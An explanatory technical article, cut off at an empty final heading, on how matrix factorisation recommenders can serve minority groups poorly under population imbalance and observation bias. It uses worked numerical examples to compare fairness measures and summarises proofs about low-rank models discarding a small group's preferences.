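# Matrix factorisation under population imbalance and observation bias: why the standard model struggles with minority groups

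## How matrix factorisation learns from ratings, and two ways the data can be skewed

Matrix factorisation predicts how much a person will like an item, such as a film or a university course, from past ratings by that person and others. It belongs to collaborative filtering, a family of recommendation methods that rely on past behaviour and need no description of the items or the people. The method became widely known through the Netflix Prize, a contest announced in 2006 by the film-rental company, which released more than 100 million ratings by about 500,000 customers and offered $1 million to the first team to beat its own system by 10 per cent. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) set out the method in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* while their team was leading the contest.

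A matrix factorisation model learns only from the ratings people have given. If a group of people is rare in the data, or seldom rates some kinds of items, the model's predictions for that group can be worse even when every rating is honest. *Beyond Parity* (Yao and Huang, 2017) illustrates this problem with course recommendations at a university where few women study science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), an example that later papers have reused.

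### Filling a gap in a table

Suppose four students have rated some of four courses from 1 to 5. The students and their ratings are invented.

| | Programming | Statistics | Drama | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | – | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Chloe | – | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 2 | – |

The task is to predict what Dev would give Poetry. A first guess uses only general tendencies. The 13 known ratings average 3. Dev is a harsh rater, about one point below the average, and students tend to rate Poetry half a point above it. Those two corrections are the offset terms, one number per user and one per item, and with them the guess is 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. (Much of the literature calls offsets "biases", which has nothing to do with the observation bias defined below.)

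Offsets leave out the match between this student and this course. To capture it, the model gives every student and every course a short list of numbers, a vector. One set of values that suits the table is this:

| | Offset | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | (1, 0.5) |
| Ben | +1 | (1, −0.5) |
| Chloe | 0 | (−1, 0.5) |
| Dev | −1 | (−1, −0.5) |
| Programming | +0.5 | (1, 1) |
| Statistics | −0.5 | (1, −1) |
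| Drama | −0.5 | (−1, 1) |
| Poetry | +0.5 | (−1, −1) |

The match is the dot product of the two vectors: multiply them position by position and add the results. For Dev and Poetry that is (−1 × −1) + (−0.5 × −1) = 1.5. The prediction is therefore 2.5 + 1.5 = 4, a high mark from a student who has so far given nothing above 2. The same sum reproduces all 13 known ratings exactly. In symbols, for user u and item i,

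predicted rating = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + pᵤ · qᵢ

where μ is the overall average, the two b terms are the offsets, and p and q are the vectors.

A reader might interpret the first number in each vector as technical versus literary and the second as practical versus theoretical, but these labels are added afterwards, since the model is only fitted to the ratings. Koren and colleagues note that some dimensions in film data correspond to something obvious, such as comedy versus drama, while others can't be interpreted. They describe vectors of 20 to 100 numbers as typical.

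### What training rewards

The table above has 13 ratings, and the model has 24 adjustable numbers. Many other settings of those numbers would fit the ratings just as well but give Dev a quite different mark for Poetry. A model with this much freedom can overfit, meaning it fits chance variation in the known ratings and predicts new ones badly. Real datasets are larger but far emptier. In the Netflix data, only about 1 per cent of customer-film pairs have a rating.

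Training deals with this by minimising a sum of two parts. In the version that Koren and colleagues give, it is

Σ (rᵤᵢ − μ − bᵤ − bᵢ − pᵤ · qᵢ)² + λ (‖pᵤ‖² + ‖qᵢ‖² + bᵤ² + bᵢ²)

where r is the actual rating and the sum runs over known ratings only. The first part rewards predictions that land close to the ratings on record, and because it squares the errors, one large miss costs more than several small ones. The second part is the regularisation penalty. It rewards small offsets and short vectors, so a number moves away from zero only if doing so improves the fit enough to pay for itself. The constant λ sets the price, and practitioners usually choose it by testing several values on ratings that they held back from training. Yao and Huang use a close variant which averages the squared errors and penalises only the vectors.

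Both versions weight every known rating equally in the error part, so a group that supplies a tenth of the ratings accounts for a tenth of the error terms, and missing ratings contribute none.

The penalty has the largest effect on users and items with few ratings. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) give the formula for an item's offset when everything else is fixed. It is the sum of what remains of the item's ratings after subtracting the other terms, divided by the number of ratings plus λ. If λ = 5 and a course's ratings run half a point above what the rest of the model predicts, its offset is 0.475 with 95 ratings but only 0.25 with 5. The penalty affects vectors in the same way, so a new user's vector starts near zero, and the model treats that person as having no particular taste until enough ratings accumulate.

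One common training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, goes through the known ratings one at a time. It predicts each rating, computes the error, and adjusts the user's vector and the item's vector slightly. The item's vector changes in proportion to the error multiplied by the user's vector. A course's vector therefore moves only when somebody rates the course, and it moves along that rater's vector. If nearly all the ratings of a programming course come from men, then men's ratings have almost entirely shaped the course's vector, which the model also uses to predict women's ratings.

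### Rank and singular values

Rank counts the independent patterns in a table. In the example, the part of the ratings that offsets cannot explain consists of two patterns laid on top of each other. The technical-literary pattern adds or subtracts 1 in every cell, and the practical-theoretical pattern adds or subtracts 0.5. Two patterns make rank 2. The length of the vectors caps the rank of their dot products, so vectors of two numbers can hold both patterns and vectors of one number could hold only one. (Offsets can add at most two more to the rank of the full table of predictions.)

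Each pattern has a strength, called its singular value, which is 4 for the technical-literary pattern and 2 for the practical-theoretical pattern. Dropping a pattern adds a total squared error across the table equal to the square of its singular value, here 16 or 4. A rank-1 model can keep only one pattern, so its squared error is smallest when it keeps the technical-literary one. In any complete table, a rank-1 model likewise minimises squared error by keeping the strongest pattern. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the procedure that finds the patterns. A singular value depends on both how many people share a pattern and how strongly each of them feels it.

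Regularisation also affects the singular values. *Matrix Completion and Low-Rank SVD via Fast Alternating Least Squares* (Hastie, Mazumder and colleagues, 2014) proves that for a complete table the penalty on vector length lowers every singular value by the same amount, λ (with half the squared error and half the penalty in the objective), and sets to zero any that would become negative. Weaker patterns therefore lose a larger share of their strength. If we fill in the example's three gaps from the model, hold the offsets fixed and set λ to 1, the strong pattern falls from 4 to 3, losing a quarter of its strength, and the weak one falls from 2 to 1, losing half. Dev's predicted mark for Poetry drops from 4 to 3.5. At λ = 2 the weak pattern disappears, even though the vectors have enough dimensions to represent it, and the prediction drops to 3.

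The theorem needs a table without gaps, and ordinary SVD is not defined when entries are missing. For incomplete tables, Hastie and colleagues discuss a method that fills the gaps with its current predictions, shrinks the singular values of the filled table, and repeats until nothing changes. The theorem's rule helps explain what happens in each round, but it does not directly give the final answer, which also depends on which cells were empty.

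Longer vectors may recover lost patterns, and Koren and colleagues found that accuracy on the Netflix data improved as they lengthened them. But each added dimension means more numbers to estimate from the same ratings. Goyal and colleagues defend a model with a single dimension for this reason, since their typical rater has scored fewer than 1 per cent of the items and extra dimensions may pick up noise.

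### Where such models are in use

Their case is Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, in which volunteers write notes on misleading posts and others rate the notes. The algorithm is a matrix factorisation with an offset for each rater, an offset for each note, and one dimension that captures ideology. Recommenders normally use the predicted rating, whereas Community Notes uses the note's offset, which is high only if raters of differing ideology find the note helpful. YouTube, TikTok and Meta have launched similar programmes.

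Large commercial recommenders have mostly replaced plain matrix factorisation with two-tower models, a change that *MIMA* (2026) traces. In these models, one neural network turns information about the user into a vector and a second does the same for the item. The score is usually still a dot product. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) explains that the appeal is speed, because the system can compute all the item vectors in advance and then search for those that best match a user. *From Sessions to Serving* (2026) describes a live content service that uses a two-tower model and aims to answer 95 per cent of requests within 100 milliseconds.

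Work on factorisation itself continues. *Ultra Fast Warm Start Solution for Graph Recommendations* (2025) starts from the SVD formula to update the vectors of users with new activity without retraining the whole model. *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization* (2025) uses SVD to bring the vectors from separate training runs into one standard form. Findings about matrix factorisation only partly apply to two-tower models. The dot product caps the rank of both, but two-tower models take in descriptions of users and items, and their training objectives can differ.

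### Population imbalance and observation bias

Neither the prediction formula nor the training objective has a term for gender, age or any other group. The model infers taste from behaviour. Koren and colleagues describe an optional extension that adds a vector for each known attribute of a user, but the standard model does not include it. The standard model therefore has no gender input to remove, and any difference in how well it serves men and women has to arise from the ratings. Researchers use group labels only afterwards, to compare the predictions for each group.

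In the course example, Yao and Huang divide students into four types: women who enjoy and would excel in STEM, women who do not, and the same two types of men. The recommender may have access to a student's gender, but not to which of the four types the student belongs to.

Population imbalance means that different types of users appear in the data in unequal numbers. Because of social pressures, there may be far fewer women who succeed in STEM than women who do not, and the reverse among men. This imbalance can exist even when a university has as many women as men. Women who like programming and men who dislike it are then minorities within their own gender. A minority group in this sense is any group with little weight in the training data.

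Observation bias means that the chance of a rating being recorded depends on the type of user and the type of item. For example, advisers may rarely suggest STEM courses to women, who then take and rate fewer of them. A recommender trained on those ratings has little evidence that women like such courses, so it may also rarely suggest them, which can perpetuate the bias.

Population imbalance and observation bias can produce the same shortage of ratings on a given course. If 100 of 500 women enjoy STEM and every woman has a 40 per cent chance of rating a programming course, the course collects on average 40 ratings from the women who enjoy STEM and 160 from the others. If the 500 are instead split evenly, but the women who enjoy STEM have only a 10 per cent chance of rating the course while the others still have a 40 per cent chance, it collects on average 25 and 100, the same ratio of one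 to four. Population imbalance alone leaves the smaller group with few ratings on every course, whereas observation bias can leave a group with plenty of ratings for poetry and almost none for programming.

Both problems come from whose opinions are recorded and about what, not from false ratings. Yao and Huang assume throughout that students report what they really think, though they concede that this assumption will often fail in practice, for instance when a student marks a course down because the classroom was unwelcoming. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better balance of raters would correct that sort of error.

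Observation bias is harder to separate from a third condition, in which ratings are missing not at random. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) applies a standard statistical classification to ratings. Data are missing completely at random if the chance that a rating is missing does not depend on any rating. They are missing at random if that chance depends only on recorded ratings. They are missing not at random if it depends on what the missing rating would have been, even after allowing for what is known. The paper's study included 35,786 users of Yahoo's internet radio service. Among the 5,400 survey participants who already had at least ten ratings on record, 64.85 per cent said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. About 94 per cent said they very often rate songs they love, against 37 per cent for songs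 they feel neutral about. These are self-reports, but they clearly suggest that the gaps are not random.

Ratings can be missing completely at random even when the population is imbalanced, because a small group stays small however evenly its members rate. Under observation bias, whether ratings are missing at random depends on the information available to the model. Suppose women who enjoy STEM rate programming courses more often than women who do not, but within each type, the choice to rate a course is unrelated to opinion of that course. If the data included each woman's type, a missing rating would give no further information about her opinion. Without the type, among women whose other ratings are similar, those who have not rated a programming course are somewhat more likely to be women who would have disliked it. The rating is therefore missing not at random, given the model's data.

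Some later papers use "population imbalance" differently. Cho, Choi and Suh (2022), in *Equal Experience in Recommender Systems*, cite Yao and Huang for the term but define it as a difference in true preferences between two groups, and they simulate it with equal numbers of men and women. *FairRoad* (2022) does the same with 400 of each. The shift in meaning is understandable, because if most women in the data dislike STEM and most men like it, the averages for the two genders also differ. But we can learn little about what happens to a small group from a gap between two equally large ones. When Cho and colleagues report that recommendations become less equal as population imbalance grows, they are describing the effect of diverging tastes. Here the term always refers to numbers of users.

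## Measures of unequal prediction and what each one misses

Yao and Huang use five measures to compare how well a model predicts for two groups. They took one, non-parity, from earlier work and proposed the other four. All five compare group averages, and each can be zero while one group gets much worse predictions than the other.

Take a single course. Let w be the average prediction for the women who rated it, minus the average rating those women gave. Let m be the same difference for men. A negative w means that the model underestimates how much women like the course. The four measures that Yao and Huang introduced combine w and m for each course, then average over all courses:

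value unfairness = average of |w − m|

absolute unfairness = average of | |w| − |m| |

underestimation unfairness = average of |max(0, −w) − max(0, −m)|

overestimation unfairness = average of |max(0, w) − max(0, m)|

Non-parity leaves the actual ratings out and pools all courses:

non-parity = |average prediction for women − average prediction for men|

Each formula measures a different harm. Value unfairness is large when the model consistently overestimates one group's preferences and underestimates the other's, for example by recommending STEM courses to men who aren't interested in them but not to women who would enjoy them. Absolute unfairness ignores the direction of the errors and compares only their size, so it is high when one group gets good recommendations and the other gets poor ones. Underestimation matters most where missing a good recommendation does more harm than making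 an unnecessary one, as when a top student never hears of a subject she would excel in. Overestimation matters where checking each suggestion takes a lot of time. Non-parity reflects a separate concern, that predictions differ by gender at all.

### One course, five scores

Suppose women rate a course 4.0 on average, men rate it 3.0, and the model predicts 3.5 for everyone. The average error is then w = −0.5 for women and m = +0.5 for men, so value unfairness is |−0.5 − 0.5| = 1.0. The model underestimates only women's ratings and overestimates only men's, each by 0.5, so underestimation unfairness and overestimation unfairness are both 0.5. Absolute unfairness is 0 because both errors are the same size, and non-parity is 0 because both groups have the same average prediction.

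The first row of the table gives this case. The other rows keep the same ratings and change the predictions.

| Prediction for women, men | Value | Absolute | Under | Over | Non-parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5, 3.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4.0, 3.0 (both correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3.5, 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3.5, 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3.1, 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

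The definitions imply that value unfairness equals underestimation plus overestimation unfairness, and that absolute unfairness can never exceed value unfairness. The scores that Yao and Huang published for MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, don't quite match the first relationship. For the standard model, they give a value unfairness of 0.234, but underestimation and overestimation unfairness add up to 0.260. Their code presumably differed somewhere from the printed formulas.

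None of the five scores shows which group is worse off. Swapping men and women leaves every score unchanged, so an underestimation score of 0.5 could mean that the model underestimates women or that it underestimates men. Anyone using these measures to look for harm to a particular group also has to report w and m.

### The argument over parity

In the second row of the table, non-parity is 1.0 even though the model is exactly right about both groups. This is Yao and Huang's main objection to the measure. Equal average predictions make sense only if preferences are unrelated to group membership, but tastes in films and courses vary with gender and age. Forcing the averages together can therefore make the recommendations worse.

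A parity rule meant to protect a minority can also leave it with most of the error. If this course were the whole catalogue and women supplied half the ratings, the common prediction with the smallest squared error would be 3.5. If women supplied only a tenth of the ratings, it would be 3.1, as in the last row. That is 0.9 too low for women and 0.1 too high for men.

Non-parity is also easy to satisfy with little change to a model's predictions. It pools all courses, so a model can predict high marks for women in poetry and low marks in programming, do the reverse for men, and still score 0. *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023), a survey of work on fairness to users, describes a stricter version that compares the two groups' average predictions for each item.

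The argument for parity is that the ratings themselves may be unfair. In *Recommendation Independence*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2018) propose that a recommendation should be statistically independent of a chosen sensitive feature, so that knowing the recommendation reveals nothing about the feature. One of their examples is matching job applicants to employers. If past employers gave women lower marks than their work deserved, a model that reproduced those marks perfectly would score 0 on all four of Yao and Huang's measures while repeating the prejudice. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) points out that requiring equal errors relative to the feedback people actually gave assumes that this feedback is fair and reliable, whereas independence allows for it to be unfair.

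Independence can also be the goal for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The law may forbid the use of certain information. An online shop that sells its own goods alongside those of its tenants may need to show that it doesn't favour its own. Someone looking for new contacts on a social network may want suggestions that don't depend on political opinion. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) explains that in the scheme of Kamishima and colleagues, a user or a manager chooses the feature that predictions should be independent of, which can describe items as well as people. In one of their demonstrations, the standard model gave higher predictions to films from before 1990 than to later ones, and the independence term brought the distributions of predictions for the two groups closer together.

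Non-parity, as Yao and Huang define it, tests only whether average predictions are equal, which does not guarantee independence. Suppose a model predicts 3 for every woman, 1 for half the men and 5 for the other half, and the system recommends anything above 4. The averages are equal, but half the men get a recommendation and no woman does. Kamishima and colleagues criticise their own earlier methods for matching only averages, and the 2018 paper adds methods that also account for the spread of predictions.

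The objection about differing tastes also applies to full independence. Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021), in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, point out that a parity rule for hiring requires a set proportion of women even when few of the women who applied are well qualified. Whether to aim for equal or accurate predictions depends on why the groups' ratings differ, which the ratings alone can't show. If women rate programming low because the subject bores them, equal predictions would only bring them unwanted suggestions. But if the cause is how the class treated them, accurate predictions would steer other women away from a subject they might enjoy.

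Cho and colleagues take the second possibility seriously. If women's recorded ratings of science are close to zero, they argue, reducing value unfairness encourages predictions close to zero, and the system hardly ever suggests science to women. Their alternative turns each prediction into a yes or no, according to whether it reaches a threshold, and then looks at every combination of user group and item group:

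DEE = sum over combinations of |share of yes overall − share of yes in that combination|

The paper illustrates the problem with three women, three men, three literature courses and three science courses. The model predicts yes for every woman in literature and every man in science, and no otherwise. Each gender gets the same share of yes predictions and so does each subject, so simple parity measures are 0. DEE is 2, because the overall share is one half and each of the four combinations differs from it by one half. A second measure, DER, compares each combination with the share for its user group instead, so DER is 0 even if one gender gets more yes predictions in total, provided they are spread evenly over subjects.

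DEE measures exposure to different kinds of item and does not account for what people want. If the women and men in the illustration really had such divided tastes, a perfect model would score 2, while a model that decided every user-item pair by coin toss would score about 0, given enough users and items. DEE therefore suits a university that has decided to broaden what students see, but it cannot test whether a model predicts a minority's preferences accurately.

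### Errors that cancel

Even if the ratings are trustworthy, group averages can hide large errors. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Yao and Huang's paper, wrote that one could easily imagine a model that has none of the biases the paper defines but still "performs terribly for one group and great for the other". The reviewer valued the paper's attention to whether predictions are too high or too low, but wanted accuracy measured rating by rating.

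Suppose the model overestimates half the women by 2 points, underestimates the other half by 2, and is exactly right about every man. Then w and m are both 0, and so are all four measures. Even absolute unfairness is 0, because its formula averages the errors before taking the absolute value.

Yao and Huang seem to have overlooked that, under their formulas, absolute unfairness never exceeds value unfairness. They describe a case in which predictions for women are off by 2 points in either direction and predictions for men are within 1 point, and say that absolute unfairness would be high while value unfairness may be low. If the women's errors go in both directions on the same course, they cancel, and both scores can be near zero. If the errors go up on one course and down on another, both scores are high.

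Population imbalance can produce this kind of cancellation. Suppose 100 of 500 women would give a programming course 5 and the other 400 would give it 2, so the average is 2.6. A model that doesn't distinguish the two groups might predict 2.6 for every woman. It then underestimates the 100 by 2.4 points and overestimates the 400 by 0.6, so the average error is 0. Because the measures compare women with men, they can miss the model's large errors for a minority of women.

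### Gaps in accuracy

Comparing the accuracy of predictions for each group avoids this cancellation. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) squares every error before averaging, so errors of +2 and −2 both count. In the reviewer's scenario, the women's RMSE is 2 and the men's is 0. In the programming example, the women's is 1.2. *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* describes a similar measure, used by Wu and colleagues in 2021, that takes the size of each person's error, averages these within each group, and then compares the groups item by item. A related measure by Xu and colleagues uses the standard deviation across groups, so it can handle more than two groups.

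Many systems show users only a list, without predicted ratings. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) scores that list. Each relevant item adds credit, with less credit for items further down, and the total is divided by the highest possible total, so a perfect list scores 1. If a student has one relevant course, the list scores 1 when that course comes first and 0.5 when it comes third. Several of the studies in the survey compare groups by NDCG or by the share of relevant items that the list contains.

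A model can have a poor RMSE and a perfect NDCG. If it predicts every course rating for women exactly one point too low, its RMSE for them is 1, but its NDCG is also 1 because the courses stay in the right order. Value unfairness would also be 1 if the men's predictions were correct, even though the women's lists would contain no ranking errors. For a service that shows only lists, a prediction error matters when it changes the order of a person's own items.

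But the gap between two groups on either measure can still miss a minority within each group. If the programming course example also included 500 men with the opposite tastes, 400 would give the course 5 and 100 would give it 2. If the model predicts the men's average of 4.4 for all of them, their RMSE is 1.2, the same as the women's, so the gap is 0. But the predictions for the 100 women who love programming and the 100 men who dislike it are all off by 2.4 points.

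Any measure based on a gap between groups also gives a good score when the groups are served equally badly, as in the fourth row of the table, where two groups are underestimated by the same amount. One way to avoid this is to track the error of the worst-served group, which falls only when that group's predictions improve. *On the Fairness of Randomized Trials for Recommendation with Heterogeneous Demographics* (2020) takes this approach.

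### From groups to individuals

Finer groups would help, but they require labels for each user's type, which recommenders rarely have. Individual measures use no labels and compare users with one another.

Group and individual measures can differ greatly. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) computed the same measures for groups and for individuals on three datasets. One was the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same score and approaches 1 when a few people have nearly all of the total. For their most accurate recommender on MovieLens, the Gini index of NDCG was 0.130 across 12 groups defined by gender, age and occupation, but 0.705 across individual users. The recommenders were large language models, though the paper mentions similar results for collaborative filtering.

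Much of that contrast is arithmetic, because group averages always vary less than individual scores. In the same table, only 37.7 per cent of users had any relevant film in their top ten. The other 62.3 per cent scored 0, which by itself puts the individual Gini index at 0.62 or more. A user with few films in the test data can easily score 0 by chance, so a high individual Gini doesn't prove that the model systematically fails particular people. Still, the group figure is a poor guide to what a single user can expect.

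The Gini index treats every difference between users as unfair. In *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026), the objection is that some users have short histories or very specific tastes, and so cannot expect the same accuracy as people who choose only popular items. Their measure, Pairwise User unFairness (PUF), gives more weight to pairs of users who resemble each other:

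PUF = average over all pairs of users of (similarity × difference in accuracy)

Similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and is calculated from the items the two users have interacted with. Accuracy can be NDCG or another score between 0 and 1. If two users have NDCG scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the pair contributes 0.4 when their similarity is 0.8, but only 0.05 when it is 0.1.

Rampisela and colleagues tested PUF on four datasets with seven recommenders. PUF responded to changes in both accuracy and similarity, whereas every earlier measure was nearly or completely insensitive to one of them. On three of the datasets, ranking the recommenders by PUF largely reversed their ranking by accuracy. On a short-video dataset, the least accurate recommender had the best PUF score, presumably because it performed about equally badly for almost everyone. PUF therefore needs to be reported alongside accuracy, as the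 group gaps do.

PUF's similarity weight has a drawback for minority groups. Someone with rare tastes resembles few other users, so poor recommendations for that person hardly affect the total. Observation bias makes this worse. A woman who would love programming but has never taken a course in it has a history unlike those of the men who share her taste, so PUF gives little weight to the difference between her recommendations and theirs.

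### Which ratings the averages include

The examples so far have mostly assumed that everyone's true rating is known. This holds in simulations, so Yao and Huang's synthetic tests compare predictions with the true expected ratings of user-item pairs left out of training. On MovieLens, they had to test on a random portion of the ratings that people chose to give, so the test data have the same gaps as the training data. Their formula for a group's average therefore covers only the members who rated the item.

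The earlier example of observation bias shows how much this can matter. Of the 250 women who enjoy STEM, 25 rated a programming course, compared with 100 of the 250 who do not. Suppose all the women who enjoy STEM would rate it 5 and all the others would rate it 2. The average recorded rating would be 2.6, but the average over all 500 women would be 3.5.

A model that predicts 2.6 for every woman has an average error of 0 on the recorded ratings, but it underestimates by 0.9 on average over all the women. A model that predicts 3.5 is right on average for the whole group, but it appears to overestimate by 0.9 on the recorded ratings. If the predictions for men are correct, value unfairness is lower for the model that predicts 2.6, even though that model is wrong about women as a group. Adding this measure to the training objective would therefore push predictions for women down.

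Measuring individual errors doesn't solve this. For the model that predicts 2.6, the women's RMSE is 1.2 on the recorded ratings and about 1.75 over all 500 women, because the women whose ratings it predicts worst are the least likely to appear in the test data. NDCG has a related weakness because tests usually count an item as relevant only if the user has interacted with it, so a good suggestion that the user never came across counts as a miss.

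If no woman has rated a course, computing w requires dividing by zero. The analyst has to drop the course or make up a value, and such courses may be the ones with the most severe observation bias. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, complains that researchers often adopt fairness measures without checking for such cases, or without knowing which outputs would produce the best and worst scores.

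Having few raters also inflates the scores by chance. Suppose the model is unbiased for both genders and individual errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. |w − m| will still average about 0.11 if 100 women and 100 men rate a course, and about 0.37 if 5 women and 100 men do. A dataset with few women can therefore show more value unfairness than a balanced one even if the model is equally good for both genders. Recomputing the score after shuffling the gender labels would roughly estimate how much of it is noise.

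Measures that don't use actual ratings, such as parity and DEE, can avoid the selection problem because an analyst can compute them from predictions for every user and item, rated or not. But they don't measure whether those predictions are right. To estimate accuracy over everyone, an analyst can weight each recorded rating by the inverse of its propensity, the probability of observing it. In the example, the 25 ratings count ten times each and the 100 ratings two and a half times each, which restores the average of 3.5. This works only if the propensities are known or well estimated. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) notes that researchers usually judge such corrections by overall accuracy rather than by fairness.

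Another option is to ask people to rate items chosen at random. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) notes that such ratings are expensive and scarce. A small random sample also contains few members of a minority group, unless researchers recruit more of them.

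## Proofs that low-rank approximation can discard a small group's preferences

Real ratings rarely show what people think of items they haven't rated. Researchers can avoid this problem by assuming that everyone's true preferences are known and proving what a model would do with them. Such proofs can show that a harm is possible and under which conditions, but not how often real data meet those conditions.

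### Two groups in one table

Suppose 100 people have each rated the same 20 items, with no missing ratings or errors. Ninety people rate the ten popular items 1 and the ten niche items 0. The other ten people do the reverse. The model has no offset terms, so each prediction is a dot product.

The table contains two patterns, one for each group. When every rating in a block is 1, the block's singular value is the square root of its number of cells, so it is 30 for the majority's 900 cells and 10 for the minority's 100. A rank-one model keeps only the stronger pattern, the majority's, so it predicts every majority rating exactly and predicts 0 for the minority on every item. The squared error is 10², or 100, which is 10 per cent of the table's total of 1,000 and all of the minority's share.

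A pattern's strength depends on the number of items and the size of the ratings as well as the size of the group. If the ten minority users all liked 90 niche items instead of ten, each group would have a block of 900 cells and the two patterns would be equally strong. If they rated their original ten items 4 instead of 1, their singular value would be 40, and the rank-one model would discard the majority's pattern.

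Groups of similar size can fare differently in real data too. Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, studied principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that, like SVD, compresses a data table by keeping its strongest patterns. *Towards a Fairer Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) summarises their experiments: PCA had a much higher average error for one population than for another, such as people with more and less education, even when the two populations were about the same size. Samadi and colleagues illustrate two possible causes. In the first, each group would fit well on a dimension of its own, but any shared dimension either favours one group or fits both badly. In the second, one group fits a single dimension perfectly and the other fits none, so choosing a different dimension would not help. The minority in the 100-person table has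 the first problem, since one dimension of its own would describe it perfectly.

### Penalties and offsets

Without regularisation, a rank-two model reproduces the table exactly. With regularisation at λ = 5, the shrinkage rule of Hastie and colleagues lowers the singular values from 30 to 25 and from 10 to 5. The model's predictions for the majority on popular items drop to 25/30, or 0.83, and its predictions for the minority on niche items drop to 5/10, or 0.5. At λ = 10, the second singular value falls to zero, and so do the predictions for the minority on niche items.

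Halving the minority's predictions doesn't by itself change the order of these users' recommendations, because their niche items still score 0.5 and the popular items 0. The order stays correct until λ reaches 10. The shrinkage affects it earlier if something else, such as an item offset, raises the popular items' scores.

But offsets can also preserve the minority's preferences. The average rating in the table is 0.5. If the model starts from that average, a single dimension is enough to fit every rating exactly, by adding 0.5 when a user and an item belong together and subtracting 0.5 when they don't. Regularisation then affects both groups equally, as the last row shows.

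| Model | Majority's predictions for popular items | Minority's predictions for niche items |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, no penalty | 1 | 0 |
| Rank 2, no penalty | 1 | 1 |
| Rank 2, λ = 5 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Rank 2, λ = 10 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Average plus one dimension, no penalty | 1 | 1 |
| Average plus one dimension, λ = 5 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

This seriously limits the example, because the standard model does have offsets. But offsets reduce the number of dimensions needed by only one, however many groups there are. Suppose 60 people like one set of ten items, 30 like a second set and 10 like a third. A model with an overall average, all the user and item offsets and one dimension predicts 0.97 for the largest group's favourites and 0.90 for the middle group's. For the smallest group, it predicts 0.12 for its own favourites and 0.51 for the middle group's, which it doesn't like at all. A second dimension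 would correct these predictions.

### The singular-value gap

Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, prove a general version of the two-group result in which each group's tastes may contain many patterns. Majority and minority users in their model have no liked items in common, so the singular values of the whole table are those of the majority block together with those of the minority block.

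The proof assumes a singular-value gap, meaning that the majority's weakest pattern is stronger than the minority's strongest. The recommender keeps only the patterns above a cut-off, which Fedorova and colleagues call an exploration limit because it represents how much a system can learn about its users. If the cut-off falls inside the gap, the recommender keeps all of the majority's patterns and none of the minority's, so the rank of what it learns equals the rank of the majority's block. In the 100-person table, any cut-off from 10 up to 30 does this.

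Every majority user then receives a favourite item. The model predicts 0 for every item for minority users and breaks ties in favour of the most popular item, so each minority user receives an item they don't like, even though the ratings are complete and sincere.

The gap is a demanding assumption because it requires a majority with strongly shared tastes. Suppose the 90 majority users consist of ten subgroups of nine, each devoted to its own ten items. Each subgroup's singular value is √90, or about 9.5, while the minority's is still 10. A rank-one model would keep the minority's pattern and lose everyone else's. In a large audience with varied tastes, a cut-off is likely to drop some of the majority's weaker patterns along with the minority's, so the loss would not fall on the minority alone.

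In their appendix, Fedorova and colleagues also relax the assumption of separate tastes, allowing minority users to like popular items somewhat as long as their favourites are niche. If the minority in the 100-person table instead give 0.5 to popular items and 1 to niche items, a rank-one model without offsets predicts about 0.56 and 0.03 for them. The predictions for popular items look reasonable, which makes the problem harder to notice, but the model ranks the minority's favourites last.

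The general proof for overlapping tastes needs a very large platform. With ratings between 0 and 1, one of its conditions is that

2^(5/2) × K × n^(3/2) / σ² < 1

where K is the largest total rating of any niche item, n is the number of items and σ is the weakest singular value among the popular items. Since σ² cannot exceed the number of users, a catalogue of 1,000 items in which the best-liked niche item has a total rating of 10 would need at least 1.8 million users. Smaller platforms may well have the same problem, as the small table does, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

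### Ratings that the system never sees

The cut-off model starts from a complete table. Fedorova and colleagues also consider a recommender that learns some ratings by showing items to users, then fills in the rest with the lowest-rank table that matches the ratings it has collected. If it has never observed a minority user liking a niche item, it can set every rating of every niche item to 0.

The proof starts with any lowest-rank table that fits the observations, keeps the part where majority users rate popular items, and sets every other entry to zero. This cannot raise the rank, because neither removing rows and columns nor padding a table with zeros can do so. The zeros also agree with the observations, so the new table is also a lowest-rank fit.

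The proof covers only the solution with the most zeros. Other tables may be equally good, and Fedorova and colleagues acknowledge that a different solver might return one in which the minority's ratings are not 0.

They give an example with ten users and ten items, where two minority users each like a single item that nobody else likes. If the system misses those 2 ratings out of 100, it loses the tastes of a fifth of the users. A system that observes half of the ratings at random misses both about a quarter of the time. But the risk falls quickly as a minority shares more favourites. In the 100-person table, 100 ratings reveal the minority's tastes. A system that observed 1 per cent of the table at random, about the density of the Netflix data, would have about a 37 per cent chance of missing them all. If it observed 10 per cent, the chance would be less than 1 in 30,000.

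Real systems don't observe ratings at random. The Yahoo radio survey suggests that people are especially likely to rate what they love, which should make the informative ratings easier to find. But observation bias makes those ratings harder to find if the system rarely shows minority users the items they would like.

### Majority users who rate niche items

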